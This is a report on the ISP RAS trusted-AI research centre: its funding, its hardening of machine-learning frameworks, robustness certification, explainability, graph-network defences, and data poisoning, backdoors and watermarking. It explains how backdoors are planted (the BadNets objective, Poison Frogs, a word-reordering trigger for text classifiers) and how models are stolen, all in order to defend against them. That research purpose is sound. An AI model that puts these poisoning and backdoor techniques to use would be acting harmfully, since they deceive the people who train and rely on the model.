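# The ISP RAS Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence: its research on trusted and secure AI

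## From secure software to trusted AI: the founding programme, 2021–2022

The Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence is part of the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS) in Moscow. It opened in 2021 with a state grant. Its staff and partners develop methods and software to check whether an attacker can fool a machine-learning system, whether anyone has tampered with its training data, and whether its underlying libraries contain exploitable errors. The Russian term for the goal is *doverennyi iskusstvennyi intellekt* (trusted artificial intelligence).

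Most of the centre's first work follows from the background of its host institute, which is much older and made its name outside AI. The academician V. P. Ivannikov founded the institute on 25 January 1994, and it works on system programming: compilers, operating systems and tools that search programs for errors. Its staff passed 700 in 2022, according to ISP RAS's *Catalogue of Technologies* (2022), and its clients then included Samsung, Huawei and the security company Kaspersky Lab. In 2024 more than 200 companies were using its tools for secure development, according to the catalogue's Russian edition, *Сборник технологий* (2024). Since 2019 the institute has also advised the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which certifies information-security products in Russia.

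### Money, partners and size

The grant came from the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", which the Ministry of Economic Development oversees. The Moscow technical university Skoltech reported in *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021) that the government opened a competition for AI research centres on 15 July 2021, with a budget of 5.4 billion roubles. The 14 eligible areas ranged from tools for analysing and verifying AI systems to applications in medicine and farming. In October a working group of 16 experts under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko chose six winners, including ISP RAS. ICT.Moscow's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021) reported grants of up to 1 billion roubles through 2024 and total funding of 7 billion, including outside money. The limit applied to each centre, since Skoltech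 (2021) announced a grant of up to 1 billion for its own centre, on carbon footprints. Six full grants would have totalled 6 billion roubles, more than the 5.4 billion budget, so the average award was probably somewhat below the limit.

Arutyun Avetisyan, the institute's director, named the partners in a 2022 article on cybersecurity and AI, *Кибербезопасность в контексте искусственного интеллекта*. The academic partners were Skoltech, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), two divisions of Moscow State University, Innopolis University, Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod, and the Academy's psychology institute and supercomputer centre. The industrial partners were Kaspersky Lab and three smaller firms (EC-leasing, Interprocom and Technoprom), which joined to supply data sets and try out the software. Skoltech, MIPT and Innopolis had won their own grants in the same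 round.

This makes credit hard to assign. The paper that sets out the programme, *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* ("Trusted artificial intelligence") by Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues (2022), has twenty authors from eight institutions, and some of its results are entirely the work of a partner institution. Its English abstract mistakenly places the centre at the Institute for Systems Analysis, where two of the authors work, although the Russian text correctly names ISP RAS.

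Counts of the centre's publications differ by a factor of nearly eight. *Research Center of the Trusted Artificial Intelligence ISP RAS, Russia*, an entry in Math-Net.Ru, a bibliographic database of the Steklov Mathematical Institute, lists 162 persons, 293 authors and 548 publications. In January 2025 slides on trusted systems, *Системное программирование и технологии создания доверенных систем*, Avetisyan (2025) gave a figure of more than 70 papers. The database entry does not include a counting method, but its total most likely covers everything by people linked to the centre, on any subject and in any journal. Avetisyan counted only papers on trusted AI that appeared at A* conferences (the top grade in a common ranking) or in Q1 journals (the most cited quarter of a field). The programme paper reported sixteen such papers in 2022, nine at conferences and seven in journals. Avetisyan's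 figure is the better guide to research on trusted AI, though it too probably includes work done at partner institutions.

### The case for new tools

Programmers write an ordinary program as a list of instructions. To make a machine-learning model, developers choose a structure, usually a neural network, and feed it examples, called training data. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. There are often millions or billions of weights. A model that recognises ducks and one that reads X-rays may run on much the same code and differ in their weights.

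An attacker can exploit this at several points. In an adversarial attack, also called an evasion attack, the attacker makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that the model gets it wrong. Avetisyan's 2022 example is a picture of a duck that a classifier takes for a horse, and he wrote that changing one pixel is sometimes enough. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, for example by adding a trigger, such as a small image fragment, to a few training examples. The model learns to give a particular wrong answer whenever the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor. Attackers can also hide several megabytes of malicious code in a model's weights with little loss of accuracy and without alerting antivirus software.

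Security engineers have two main ways of searching ordinary software for flaws. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Fuzzing runs the program again and again on malformed inputs and watches for crashes. The founding argument starts from what these methods can and cannot reach:

1. Large programs always contain errors, and some of those errors let an attacker in.
2. Firewalls and antivirus software leave the errors where they are, so developers have to find them before release.
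3. The tools for doing so examine code, while a model's behaviour lies in its data and weights.
4. A standard for trusted AI therefore has no force until somebody builds tools that can check data and models.

Avetisyan recounted the history of the first two steps in a lecture to the Academy. The lecture became the article *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* (2024), which has the same main title as the programme paper. His example is Heartbleed, an error in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read unencrypted logins and passwords from a server's memory. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and nobody noticed the error for two years. By then half a million websites were vulnerable. Cases like this pushed the industry towards the secure development lifecycle, a set of required checks that runs from design to release. Microsoft published its version in 2004, and Russia adopted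 a national standard, GOST R 56939, in 2016.

The third step matters most. Avetisyan wrote that conventional tools can analyse the source code of machine-learning libraries but cannot check a whole model, because most of the information is in its parameters. Keeping the model secret does not solve the problem either, because an attacker can develop adversarial inputs on a substitute model, and these will often fool the secret one too.

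Turdakov and colleagues concluded that the requirements officials write for AI systems could not be fully implemented unless researchers also built the means of checking them. Russia already had a 2020 standard on ways of ensuring trust in AI systems. The conclusion is convenient for an institute that makes tools, but it is hard to fault, because a developer can satisfy a rule with paperwork if no inspector can test compliance.

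The argument leaves open whether adequate tools are possible. A programmer can fix a memory error by correcting a particular line of code, and everyone can agree that it is gone, but a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input can't be traced to a single line. Avetisyan conceded part of this in 2022, when he wrote that it was still unknown whether the published defences would work in real AI systems, and that the kind of attacker researchers had studied most was rarely effective in practice. Much of the research also concerned image classification, which is only an auxiliary task in practice.

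### What "trusted" means, and what the premise leaves out

*Doverennyi* ("trusted") is an information security term, and the institute first used it in that sense. For software in general, a footnote in Avetisyan's January 2025 slides equates the noun *doverennost'* with *bezopasnost'*, which means both "security" and "safety". For AI, the same slides use a broader meaning, which comes from a definition that a presidential decree added to Russia's national AI strategy on 15 February 2024. The decree defines trusted AI technologies as those that meet security standards, whose developers have taken account of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics, and whose use rules out harm to people, violations of their basic rights and freedoms, and damage to the interests of society and the state.

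The two meanings require different kinds of proof. An engineer can report that a model withstood a given set of attacks, but not that harm is impossible, which is what the decree literally demands. Avetisyan writes in the English slides of *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that cybersecurity supplies only part of the necessary trust. The founding programme is almost entirely about security, and the ethical and political part became prominent after 2024.

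It also rests on Avetisyan's premise, stated in the 2024 article, that all existing systems are "weak AI", which draws information from a limited set of data and lacks agency. He held that "strong AI", able to build strategies and act under uncertainty at a human level, existed only in theory because there were no methods for it, and he placed it in the very distant future. By late 2026 this division fits badly, because AI agents already plan and carry out multi-step software tasks, though one can still argue over whether they have agency in a legal or philosophical sense. *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* (2026), by the institute's own engineers Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov, lists agents and multi-agent systems among the software that a draft national standard covers.

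This premise led the centre's founders to define the threat as an outsider attacking the model. The attacks they listed were poisoning the data, stealing the model and giving it deceptive inputs. None of the founding research directions deals with a model that works against its own operators.

### The directions of 2022

Turdakov and colleagues divided the programme into several directions. One was to analyse the source code of open machine-learning frameworks and produce trusted versions of them. Another, the largest, was to build tools against threats specific to AI. It had three branches: adversarial attacks; backdoors and malicious code in models; and methods for explaining what a model does. They included explanation among the security tools because an attacker can exploit a poor interpretation of a model, for instance through poisoning. The remaining directions were benchmarks, meaning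 standard sets of data and models for testing whether a system is trustworthy, and a cloud platform that would combine all the tools and that other organisations could install themselves.

To show that the threat was real, the centre's staff attacked models belonging to their scientific partners, Innopolis and Lobachevsky universities. One model outlined regions in X-ray images, and the others predicted a person's age from gene activity. The attack on the X-ray model was "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the model's internals. The attacks succeeded against both kinds of model.

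The benchmarks measure trust together with performance, because it is easy to build a model that resists every adversarial attack if it doesn't have to be accurate or fast. A classifier that gives every input the same label, for example, is perfectly stable. The team assembled test cases with text, images, video, graphs and tables, and included strong models as well as simple ones, so that defences would be tested on models people might use.

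By October 2024 Avetisyan had a timetable to 2030, with scientific foundations and tools in 2022–2024, first deployments in 2025–2027, and mass use in Russian and foreign markets after that. The main applied result of the first full year was the one closest to the institute's earlier work on secure software.

### Cleaning the frameworks

A framework is a library that developers use to build, train and run models. The main open frameworks are PyTorch, led by Meta, and TensorFlow, led by Google. Avetisyan put them at more than 7 million and 10 million lines of code respectively. Both have a fast numerical core written in C++, but most users write their programs in Python.

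C++ leaves much of memory management to the programmer, and Avetisyan's slides show how this can go wrong. A function reserves room for six characters and copies a word into it without checking the length. "Hello" fits, since its five letters and the zero that marks the end of the word make six. "Privet", the Russian for "hi", has six letters and needs seven places. The extra byte overwrites part of the neighbouring memory, which holds the address the program should return to when the function ends, so the program jumps somewhere else. An attacker who supplies the word can try to choose where it jumps.

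The team first mapped the attack surface, the places where an outsider's data enters the program, and chose to focus on the component that loads models. Training is expensive, so developers often download a finished model, frequently from a source they have no reason to trust. If the loader contains an error like the one above, an attacker can exploit it with a malformed file as soon as the victim opens the file, before the model processes any input.

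The team used Sydr, the institute's own tool, for the fuzzing. Plain fuzzing changes inputs more or less at random, which works poorly when a program checks its input strictly. If a loader continues only when the first four bytes match a fixed signature, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. Sydr adds dynamic symbolic execution to fuzzing, a combination known as hybrid fuzzing. It runs the program on a real input, treats the input's bytes as unknowns, and records each decision the program makes as a condition on those unknowns. It then solves the conditions for an input that would send the program down a different branch. The team also restored TensorFlow's fuzzing targets (small programs that pass test inputs to one part of the code) in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

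Svace, the static analyser, follows possible paths through source code, including chains of function calls, and flags places where errors could occur. ISP RAS reported in 2022 that Svace detected more than 50 types of critical error, that 60 to 90 per cent of its warnings were correct, and that its main engine could analyse the 57 million lines of Samsung's Tizen operating system in seven to eight hours. Samsung has used it as its main static analyser since 2015. The accuracy figure comes from the developer, and even if it is right, up to 40 per cent of warnings are false, so people still have to read them all.

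| Method | Errors in PyTorch | Errors in TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing with Sydr | 7 | 1 |
| Static analysis with Svace | 13 | 8 |

Turdakov and colleagues reported these results in autumn 2022. The one TensorFlow error found by fuzzing was an endless loop, which can freeze a program but does not in itself give an attacker control of it. The paper does not break down the total of 29 by severity, so the figure shows that the tools find real faults in heavily used code but gives little indication of how dangerous the frameworks had been. The search was also incomplete, as the languages Svace supported in 2022 included C++, Java and Go, but not Python. The gap in fuzzing narrowed later. *Python Fuzzing for Trustworthy Machine Learning Frameworks* (2024) describes a procedure for fuzzing Python projects with Sydr-Fuzz, the toolset built around Sydr. The procedure also removes redundant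 test inputs, sorts the crashes and estimates their severity, and measures how much of the code the tests have reached.

The team reported the errors to the frameworks' developers, proposed fixes for some of them, and collected the fixes in trusted versions called TrustTorch (based on PyTorch 1.11.0) and TrustFlow (based on TensorFlow 2.8.2). Because the original frameworks change dozens of times a day, the institute also set up a system that continuously checks new changes and keeps the trusted versions up to date. By 2024 it had released versions based on PyTorch 2.3.0 and TensorFlow 2.16.1.

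The best outside evidence for this work is that the maintainers of PyTorch and TensorFlow accept its corrections. They had accepted ten by the end of 2022. In October 2024 Avetisyan reported 47 in one framework and 30 in the other, with eleven more under review, and in January 2025 he reported a total of more than 80, the latest figure available. Accepted corrections reach everyone who uses the standard versions, in Russia or elsewhere. As more are accepted, the code of the institute's trusted versions differs less from the originals, and their value lies more in the record of checks behind them, which a certifying body wants to see.

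Kaspersky Lab built the trusted frameworks into version 3.0 of a product that detects anomalies with machine learning. TrustTorch passed state trials, and ISP RAS announced in 2024 that it had been recommended for serial production and for supply to the Russian armed forces. Vartan Padaryan, who heads a laboratory at the institute, specified in his slides on secure AI development, *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ* (2025), that TrustTorch had passed the trials as part of a larger product. He added that the search for errors extended to libraries on which the frameworks depend, such as the image library OpenCV, and that the centre's platform had stopped using pickle, a Python file format that can execute commands when opened. Dropping pickle may well do more than any single correction to reduce the danger of loading a stranger's model.

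None of this certifies a model. If a hospital trains a classifier in TrustTorch on images that a supplier has poisoned, the framework will calculate correctly and save the weights without corrupting memory, but the model will have a backdoor. A model trained on clean data can still mistake a duck for a horse under an adversarial attack, which doesn't require an error in the code. The institute's engineers treat these as separate problems. The draft national standard that Padaryan and colleagues presented in May 2026 makes a trusted framework one requirement for secure training, and it has a separate process for the training data and separate security requirements for the model.

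## Making models robust and explainable, 2021–2025

A trusted framework does not make a model harder to fool, so the programme also needed defences for the model itself. Turdakov and colleagues sorted these into two groups: smoothing the model and changing how it is trained. In a smoothed model, a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, and engineers can sometimes prove how large an attack the model will withstand.

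Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a model's answer will not change under a stated class of input changes. Such proofs are attractive because researchers had kept publishing defences that worked against the attacks of the day, and others had kept breaking them with stronger attacks.

### A guarantee against random changes

Turdakov and colleagues give as their example of such a guarantee *CC-Cert*, a method published by Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021). It is more Skoltech's work than the centre's, since four of the six authors worked at Skoltech and the other two were at Moscow State University and Huawei's Moscow laboratory. They acknowledge the grant that came through ISP RAS, but the grant agreement dates from 2 November 2021 and the first version of the paper from September, so much of the work was probably done before the grant.

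CC-Cert treats a model as a black box and estimates how often it will fail, without changing the model. CC-Cert is therefore an awkward fit under smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many altered copies of each input and so makes the model slow.

Take a picture and a type of change, say rotation by up to 10 degrees. Suppose the classifier gives "duck" a probability of 0.65 and the runner-up, "horse", 0.25. Half the gap between them is d = 0.2. Now rotate the picture by a random angle, and let Z be the largest change in the probability of any class. If Z is below 0.2, "duck" has lost less than 0.2 and no rival has gained as much as 0.2, so "duck" is still ahead. The label can change only if Z is at least d, and the Chernoff–Cramér bound limits how often that happens:

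P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td)

Here E is the average over random rotations, and t is any positive number. The bound comes from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with average m can reach a level a at most m/a of the time. Applying the inequality to exp(tZ) instead of Z gives a much tighter limit when large changes are rare. If t = 50 and the average of exp(50Z) is 90, the denominator is exp(10), or about 22,026, and the bound is about 0.004, so at most about four random rotations in a thousand can change the label. Every t gives a valid bound, so the best choice of t is the one that gives the smallest bound.

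The true average is unknown in practice, and a sample average can be too low, which would make the guarantee false. Pautov and colleagues therefore draw 200 random versions of the picture, compute the bound, and repeat this 30 times. They divide the largest of the 30 results by 0.9 as a further margin. They prove that the probability of the final figure being too low is less than one in a billion, provided that exp(tZ) is skewed towards large values and has a standard deviation roughly equal to its mean.

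CC-Cert's guarantee depends on that condition. Suppose one rotation in 100,000 changes the label and the rest barely move the probabilities. The 6,000 samples would miss the bad rotation about 94 times in 100, and the method could then certify a failure rate below one in ten billion. This would not contradict the theorem, because exp(tZ) varies far more in this case than the condition allows, but the problem would not be visible in the samples. The proof also treats t as fixed, while the algorithm picks the best t from the same samples. The condition lets CC-Cert use fewer samples than the classical alternative, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which counts failures and needs at least 10,000 samples to certify a failure rate of one in 10,000. Clopper–Pearson makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

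There is a bigger gap for security, because an attacker doesn't rotate a picture at random. If a single angle fools the model, the attacker will use it, however rare it is among random draws. Pautov and colleagues say that they did not analyse the worst case. Giving up a worst-case guarantee makes certification much easier. *PROVEN* (2018), an earlier probabilistic method for added noise, improved on a worst-case certificate by up to about 75 per cent by accepting 99.99 per cent confidence instead of certainty.

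The experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with 500 test images each time and nine kinds of change. As a simple attack, the team also tried 20 fixed settings of each change and counted the images that the model classified correctly at all 20 settings. The table gives some of the results, with certificates for a failure rate below one in 10,000.

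| Change | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Correct at all 20 settings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | Original | 99.3% | 18.8% | 16.4% |
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | Altered | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | Original | 91.2% | 73.4% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | Altered | 87.8% | 72.4% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | Original | 91.2% | 12.2% | 11.0% |
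| CIFAR-10, blur | Altered | 81.1% | 60.4% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast up to 40% | Original | 91.2% | 91.6% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast up to 40% | Altered | 88.7% | 88.0% | 74.2% |

Ordinary accuracy is measured on the whole test set, which is why 91.6 can exceed 91.2. The certified share is usually a few points below the share that passed the simple attack, so the bound is fairly tight, although the gap reaches 22 points for changes in contrast. For scaling combined with brightness, the certified share is the higher of the two. On CIFAR-10, 52 images had a certificate for a failure rate below one in ten billion, but only 51 survived all 20 settings. At least one certified image therefore failed, which is possible because the guarantee is about random changes.

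The choice of training images made a much larger difference than anything else. Training on rotated digits raised the certified share from 16 to 98 per cent with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Training on blurred photographs raised the certified share by 47 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points.

### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training goes further and trains the model on changes that an opponent has chosen. It is a min–max problem:

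min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

The opponent chooses the change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the model's error L on input x as large as possible. The trainer chooses the weights w that keep this worst error small on average. Nobody can solve the opponent's problem exactly for a neural network, so engineers approximate the solution. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recalculates the direction after each, and brings the total change back within ε whenever it exceeds that limit.

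Mathematicians in the programme studied the general form of such problems. Turdakov and colleagues describe how an attack turns an optimisation problem into a search for a saddle point, where the minimising player can't lower the value and the maximising player can't raise it. They cite new methods that provably find such points as fast as any method can. Another new method handles an opponent who slightly falsifies each value the optimiser requests. It is simultaneously optimal in the number of values it requests, in how much work can run in parallel, and in how much falsification it tolerates. These proofs require convex problems, which are bowl-shaped for the minimising player, so they don't certify a neural network, whose error surface lacks that shape.

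A model trained this way usually loses some accuracy on unaltered data, partly because it learns to ignore clues that are informative but easy to alter. In *Framework GNN-AID*, Lukyanov, Drobyshevskiy and colleagues (2025) measured this loss on Cora, a standard data set of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, which the model must sort into seven subjects. Averaged over 15 runs, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered data from 90 to 88 per cent, a loss no larger than the variation between runs. Under a PGD attack, it raised accuracy from 57 to 78 per cent. Gradient regularisation, which penalises the model during training if its output changes sharply with its input, did not lower accuracy on unaltered data (91 per cent) but raised accuracy under attack to only 70 per cent.

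That is a good trade-off, but the attack still lowers the defended model's score by ten points, and the result covers only one attack on one small data set. A stronger attacker could do more damage, as has happened with earlier defences that had no proof of robustness.

The programme's research on training also covered problems other than adversarial attacks. Turdakov and colleagues report a procedure that generates artificial motion for training video models. They used it for matting, the task of separating a person from the background. It multiplied the amount of training material and made the result steadier from frame to frame when the person or the camera moved.

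### Explaining a decision

The founders wanted explanations for security reasons. Avetisyan gave a broader reason in January 2025, saying that people have to know why they trust AI. He added that AI must not make the final decision when someone's life or health depends on it. A doctor making such a decision needs the model to provide an explanation as well as a label.

The methods of 2022 were based on a geometric view of neural networks. A neuron multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, and its output depends on whether the total passes a threshold. With two features, the points exactly at the threshold form a straight line. With more features, they form a hyperplane, the line's higher-dimensional equivalent. Each neuron in the first layer therefore divides the space of possible inputs in two, while later neurons receive inputs that earlier ones have already transformed.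 Turdakov and colleagues built a test bench that draws these divisions for a small network with two features and two classes, and derived further methods from the picture.

One method explains a label by showing the training examples that the model treats as most similar to the input. A radiologist could look at the five closest X-rays and judge whether the resemblance is medical or accidental. Another method builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, that imitates the network. Each end point of the tree corresponds to one of the sectors between the cuts, or to several merged together, and the training examples there show how far to trust the answer. The answer is well supported if 198 of the 200 examples in a sector have the same label, but it is a guess if the sector holds only four examples, split evenly.

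Turdakov and colleagues write that these approaches can apply to fully connected networks of any size. That is right in principle, but the number of sectors grows rapidly with the size of the network. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 sectors, while a hundred neurons with a hundred input features can create 2^100, a 31-digit number. Almost all of those sectors would contain no training examples, so the method's usefulness depends on how well it merges them. The programme paper gives no figures on how closely the tree follows the network. For image networks the team proposed a different method, which reconstructs a picture from a point in the model's internal space.

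A less demanding goal is to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. In 2022, Vazhentsev and colleagues developed two detectors for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The first makes many variants of a network by switching off different weights in its last layer. If the variants disagree about a text, its label is doubtful. Since only the last layer differs, the layers below, which require more computation, need to run only once. The second detector measures the distance between the model's internal representation of a text and the nearest representations from its training data, on the theory that a model is unreliable on unfamiliar texts. According to Turdakov and colleagues, the two detectors were considerably more reliable than more computationally intensive methods at catching errors in classifying texts and identifying names.

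These detectors are probably the most practical of the 2022 methods, because a system can send doubtful cases to a person. But they are designed to catch errors that occur without an attack. An attacker who knows about the distance check could look for an altered text that fools the model while staying close to familiar examples.

### Explanation and defence on graphs

The centre's main attempt to bring robustness and explanation together is GNN-AID, an open-source library for graph neural networks. These networks process items and the links between them, such as papers and citations, atoms and bonds, or products that people buy together. Each layer combines an item's features with those of its neighbours, so in a two-layer network the item's label also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. An attacker can change an item's features, or add and remove links some distance from it.

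In May 2025, GNN-AID, a library by Lukyanov and colleagues, mostly from the centre, had eight explanation methods, seven attacks and seven defences. GreatX had more attacks (18) and defences (17) but no explanation methods, while GraphFramEx had 15 explanation methods but no attacks or defences. GNN-AID's advantage is that users can run all three on the same model, including through a web page that requires no coding. *Framework GNN-AID Graph Neural Network Analysis, Interpretation and Defense*, the 2026 conference version by Lukianov, Drobyshevskiy and colleagues, lists ten explanation methods, twelve attacks and nine defences. It acknowledges a new grant through ISP RAS, dated June 2025.

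Experiments with the library first showed that defences can interfere with each other. On the Cora dataset, the team combined adversarial training with the Jaccard defence, which removes links between dissimilar papers because poisoning attacks tend to add such links. Against poisoning alone, the Jaccard defence raised accuracy from 67 to 76 per cent, but adding adversarial training returned it to 67. Against PGD alone, adversarial training achieved 78 per cent, and adding the Jaccard defence reduced this to 69. No combination worked well against both attacks at once.

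Two of the authors had published the same finding in Russian a year earlier. In *Дилемма защитника* ("The defender's dilemma"), Sazonov, Lukyanov and Meleshin (2024) warned that combining defences can leave a model useless even when nobody is attacking it. They also offered a proof that defences against graph poisoning contradict adversarial training against attacks on links. These results complicate the programme's aim of collecting tools on one platform. They are also more useful than another defence would have been, because a customer would naturally install every defence available there.

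It is harder to determine whether defences also make explanations worse. In *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks*, Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues (2025) tested seven defences on six network designs and five data sets, three of citations and two of purchases. They mainly used GNNExplainer, which identifies the links and features that matter most to a prediction. Some other methods took one to three days to explain a single item in the purchase data.

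They scored the explanations on four measures. Fidelity is whether the marked part of the input reproduces the model's answer. The printed formula measures the difference between the two answers, so a perfect explanation would score 0, but in the tables 1 is the best score. Sparsity is the share of the input that the explanation marks, and stability is how far the marks move after a small random change; lower is better for both. Consistency is the agreement between repeated runs, and it was almost perfect in all cases.

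The researchers concluded that all seven defences improved explanations, probably because they smooth the model. For two-layer networks on citation data, the stability score (lower is better) fell from 1.50 without a defence to between 0.16 and 0.30 with one, and fidelity rose from 0.85 to above 0.99. The paper singles out adversarial training as bad for stability, but the score with that defence was 0.26, still far better than with none.

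These gains are probably smaller than they look. The share of the input that the explanations marked fell from 35 per cent to 2 per cent or less, which left few marks that could move. Near-perfect fidelity from so small a part of the input is also ambiguous, because a model that gave every paper the same label would score perfectly too. In three-layer networks on purchase data, fidelity fell under every defence, from 0.93 to about 0.85, but the results varied too much to be conclusive. The 2026 version of the GNN-AID paper lists "reduced fidelity under defense" among the trade-offs that users can study.

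Results were more mixed in an earlier test. Sazonov, Lukyanov and colleagues (2024), in *Так ли безопасна интерпретируемость ИИ* ("Is AI interpretability safe"), applied three defences to one two-layer design. Adversarial training improved the stability score from 2.04 to 0.22 on PubMed, a set of medical papers, but worsened it from 0.75 to 2.38 on CiteSeer, another citation set. The safest conclusion from both studies seems to be the one Lukyanov and colleagues wrote in 2025, that the existing measures need refinement because they either hardly react to a change in the model or react to too many things at once.

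Sazonov and colleagues also tested whether an explanation could help an attacker by showing which links matter. It helped a little on a graph of computer purchases, where adding links guided by the explanation changed the label in 20 to 22 per cent of cases, against 14 to 16 per cent for random additions. On PubMed, explanation-guided changes to features did worse than random ones. The attack used only one query to the model, so an attacker who made more queries might do better.

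Independent researchers have been more critical of the explanations. In *V-InFoR*, Wang, Yin and colleagues found that existing explainers are not robust when a graph contains noisy or adversarial links. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024), Li, Geisler and colleagues built an attack, GXAttack, that searches for changes to a graph that keep the model's prediction the same but can greatly change the explanation shown to the user.

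The stability scores can't detect this weakness because Lukyanov and colleagues altered up to 5 per cent of the features and removed up to 5 per cent of the items at random. Like CC-Cert's certificates, their results cover random changes but not changes chosen by an attacker. A proper test would attack each of the seven defences with a method like GXAttack and check whether the explanations stay stable. If they don't, an attacker could control what an inspector sees when relying on the explanations to find tampering.

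## Protecting data and models, 2022–2026

Anyone who inspects a model for tampering needs to know what tampering looks like. In his 2024 article, Avetisyan illustrated data poisoning with two attacks by outside researchers. In *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, the attacker trains a model towards two goals at once:

min over θ of E[ (1 − λ) · L(F(x; θ), y) + λ · L(F(x + t; θ), y*) ]

F is the model with weights θ, L is its error, t is the trigger and y* is the label the attacker wants. The left-hand term trains the model to answer correctly on ordinary inputs, the right-hand term trains it to give the attacker's label when the trigger is present, and λ sets the balance between the two. A buyer who checks only the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs will therefore find nothing wrong.

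*Poison Frogs*, by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, describes an attack that needs no trigger. The attacker chooses a picture of a dog that the model should later mistake for a fish. The attacker then slightly alters a real picture of a fish until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the dog. The altered picture still looks like a fish and has the label "fish", so a person checking the data would approve it. A model that trains on enough such pictures is likely to label the dog as a fish.

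### Removing a backdoor

Avetisyan describes two defences developed by outside researchers. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg delete the least active neurons. Few training pictures contain the trigger, so the neurons that respond to it are rarely active. Large networks usually have more neurons than they need, so deleting these reduces accuracy only slightly. But an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary pictures also activate, so Liu and colleagues train the pruned model further on clean data.

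*Februus*, by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, cleans each input without changing the model. An explanation method finds the part of the picture that most influenced the model's answer, the defender cuts it out, and a generative model fills the gap. If the trigger is a sticker on a road sign, this replaces the sticker with what looks like ordinary sign. The method works best when the trigger is small and in one place, because a faint pattern across the whole picture can't be cut out. It also depends on the explanation, which an attacker may be able to manipulate. Neither defence suits the attack with the fish and the dog, which has no trigger to find.

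The centre's own published result on backdoors is an attack on deep text classifiers that works by reordering words. Avetisyan's January 2025 slides list it as a new backdoor. Every word in the reordered text can be ordinary, so a filter that searches for strange words would miss the trigger.

Less information is available about the centre's defences. In December 2024 a Russian news item, *Новые инструменты защиты от «отравления» баз данных для обучения ИИ создали в ИСП РАН*, announced that the institute had created tools against data poisoning, but it did not explain how they work. A month later Avetisyan still described algorithms against inconspicuous image poisoning as research in progress. The announcement may refer to another item on his slides, a finished tool that finds and removes backdoors and malicious code in models trained by others.

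That tool can also plant backdoors so that users can test their detectors. It counters code hidden in a model's weights with quantisation, which rounds the weights, and distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one. Hidden code depends on the exact bits of the weights. Rounding changes many of those bits, and distillation produces a model with different weights. The tool can also run a suspect model in isolation and compare its activity with known signs of malware. Avetisyan gives no detection rates for these methods.

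### Proving that a model was copied

An attacker can steal a model without access to its file by sending it many inputs, collecting the answers and training a copy on them. Returning only labels, without probabilities, is weak protection. In experiments by Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (*Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*, 2024), copies trained on labels alone were at least as accurate on small photographs as copies trained on probabilities.

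A digital watermark can help a model's owner prove such copying, though it cannot prevent it. The owner keeps a secret set of inputs, called a trigger set, to which the model gives unusual answers. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. Owners usually make a trigger set by putting wrong labels on some training examples, which in effect plants a backdoor in the model. Too many wrong labels make the model worse, while too few provide only weak evidence. Copies also often don't reproduce the unusual answers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested 11 schemes and found most of the watermarked models vulnerable to stealing. One scheme withstood the standard attack but not an attack adapted to it.

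Pautov and colleagues find a trigger set without retraining the model:

1. Blend two pictures of different classes in random proportions, say a cat and a lorry.
2. Keep the blend only if the model assigns it to a third class, such as "frog".
3. Make 64 variants of the model by adding random noise to its weights.
4. Keep the blend only if all 64 variants also answer "frog", and repeat until there are 100 blends.

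The idea is that if an answer survives random changes to the weights, it will probably survive copying too. The table shows the share of the 100 secret answers that other models reproduced in the experiments on CIFAR-10. The rival is margin-based watermarking, the strongest of the three methods the team compared with its own.

| Model under suspicion | Pautov and colleagues | Rival |
|---|---|---|
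| Copy trained on probabilities | 85.1% | 82.0% |
| Copy trained on labels only | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| Copy trained on probabilities and true labels | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| Copy with a different network design | 80.1% | 32.0% |
| Honest model, same data set | 53–58% | Not reported |
| Honest model, different data set | 13–14% | Not reported |

The watermark survives copying better than its rival, but the fifth row shows that a model trained independently on the same public data would also reproduce more than half of the secret answers. In the closest case, the independent model matches about 58 per cent and the stolen copy about 74 per cent, and the evidence of theft is the gap between them. That may be enough for an engineer, but a court would want to know the rate of false accusations. A lower match under an older scheme could be stronger evidence, because an independent model is unlikely to reproduce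 a deliberately wrong label. Pautov and colleagues suggest also discarding blends on which unrelated models agree with the original, and they leave a provable guarantee against false accusations to future work.

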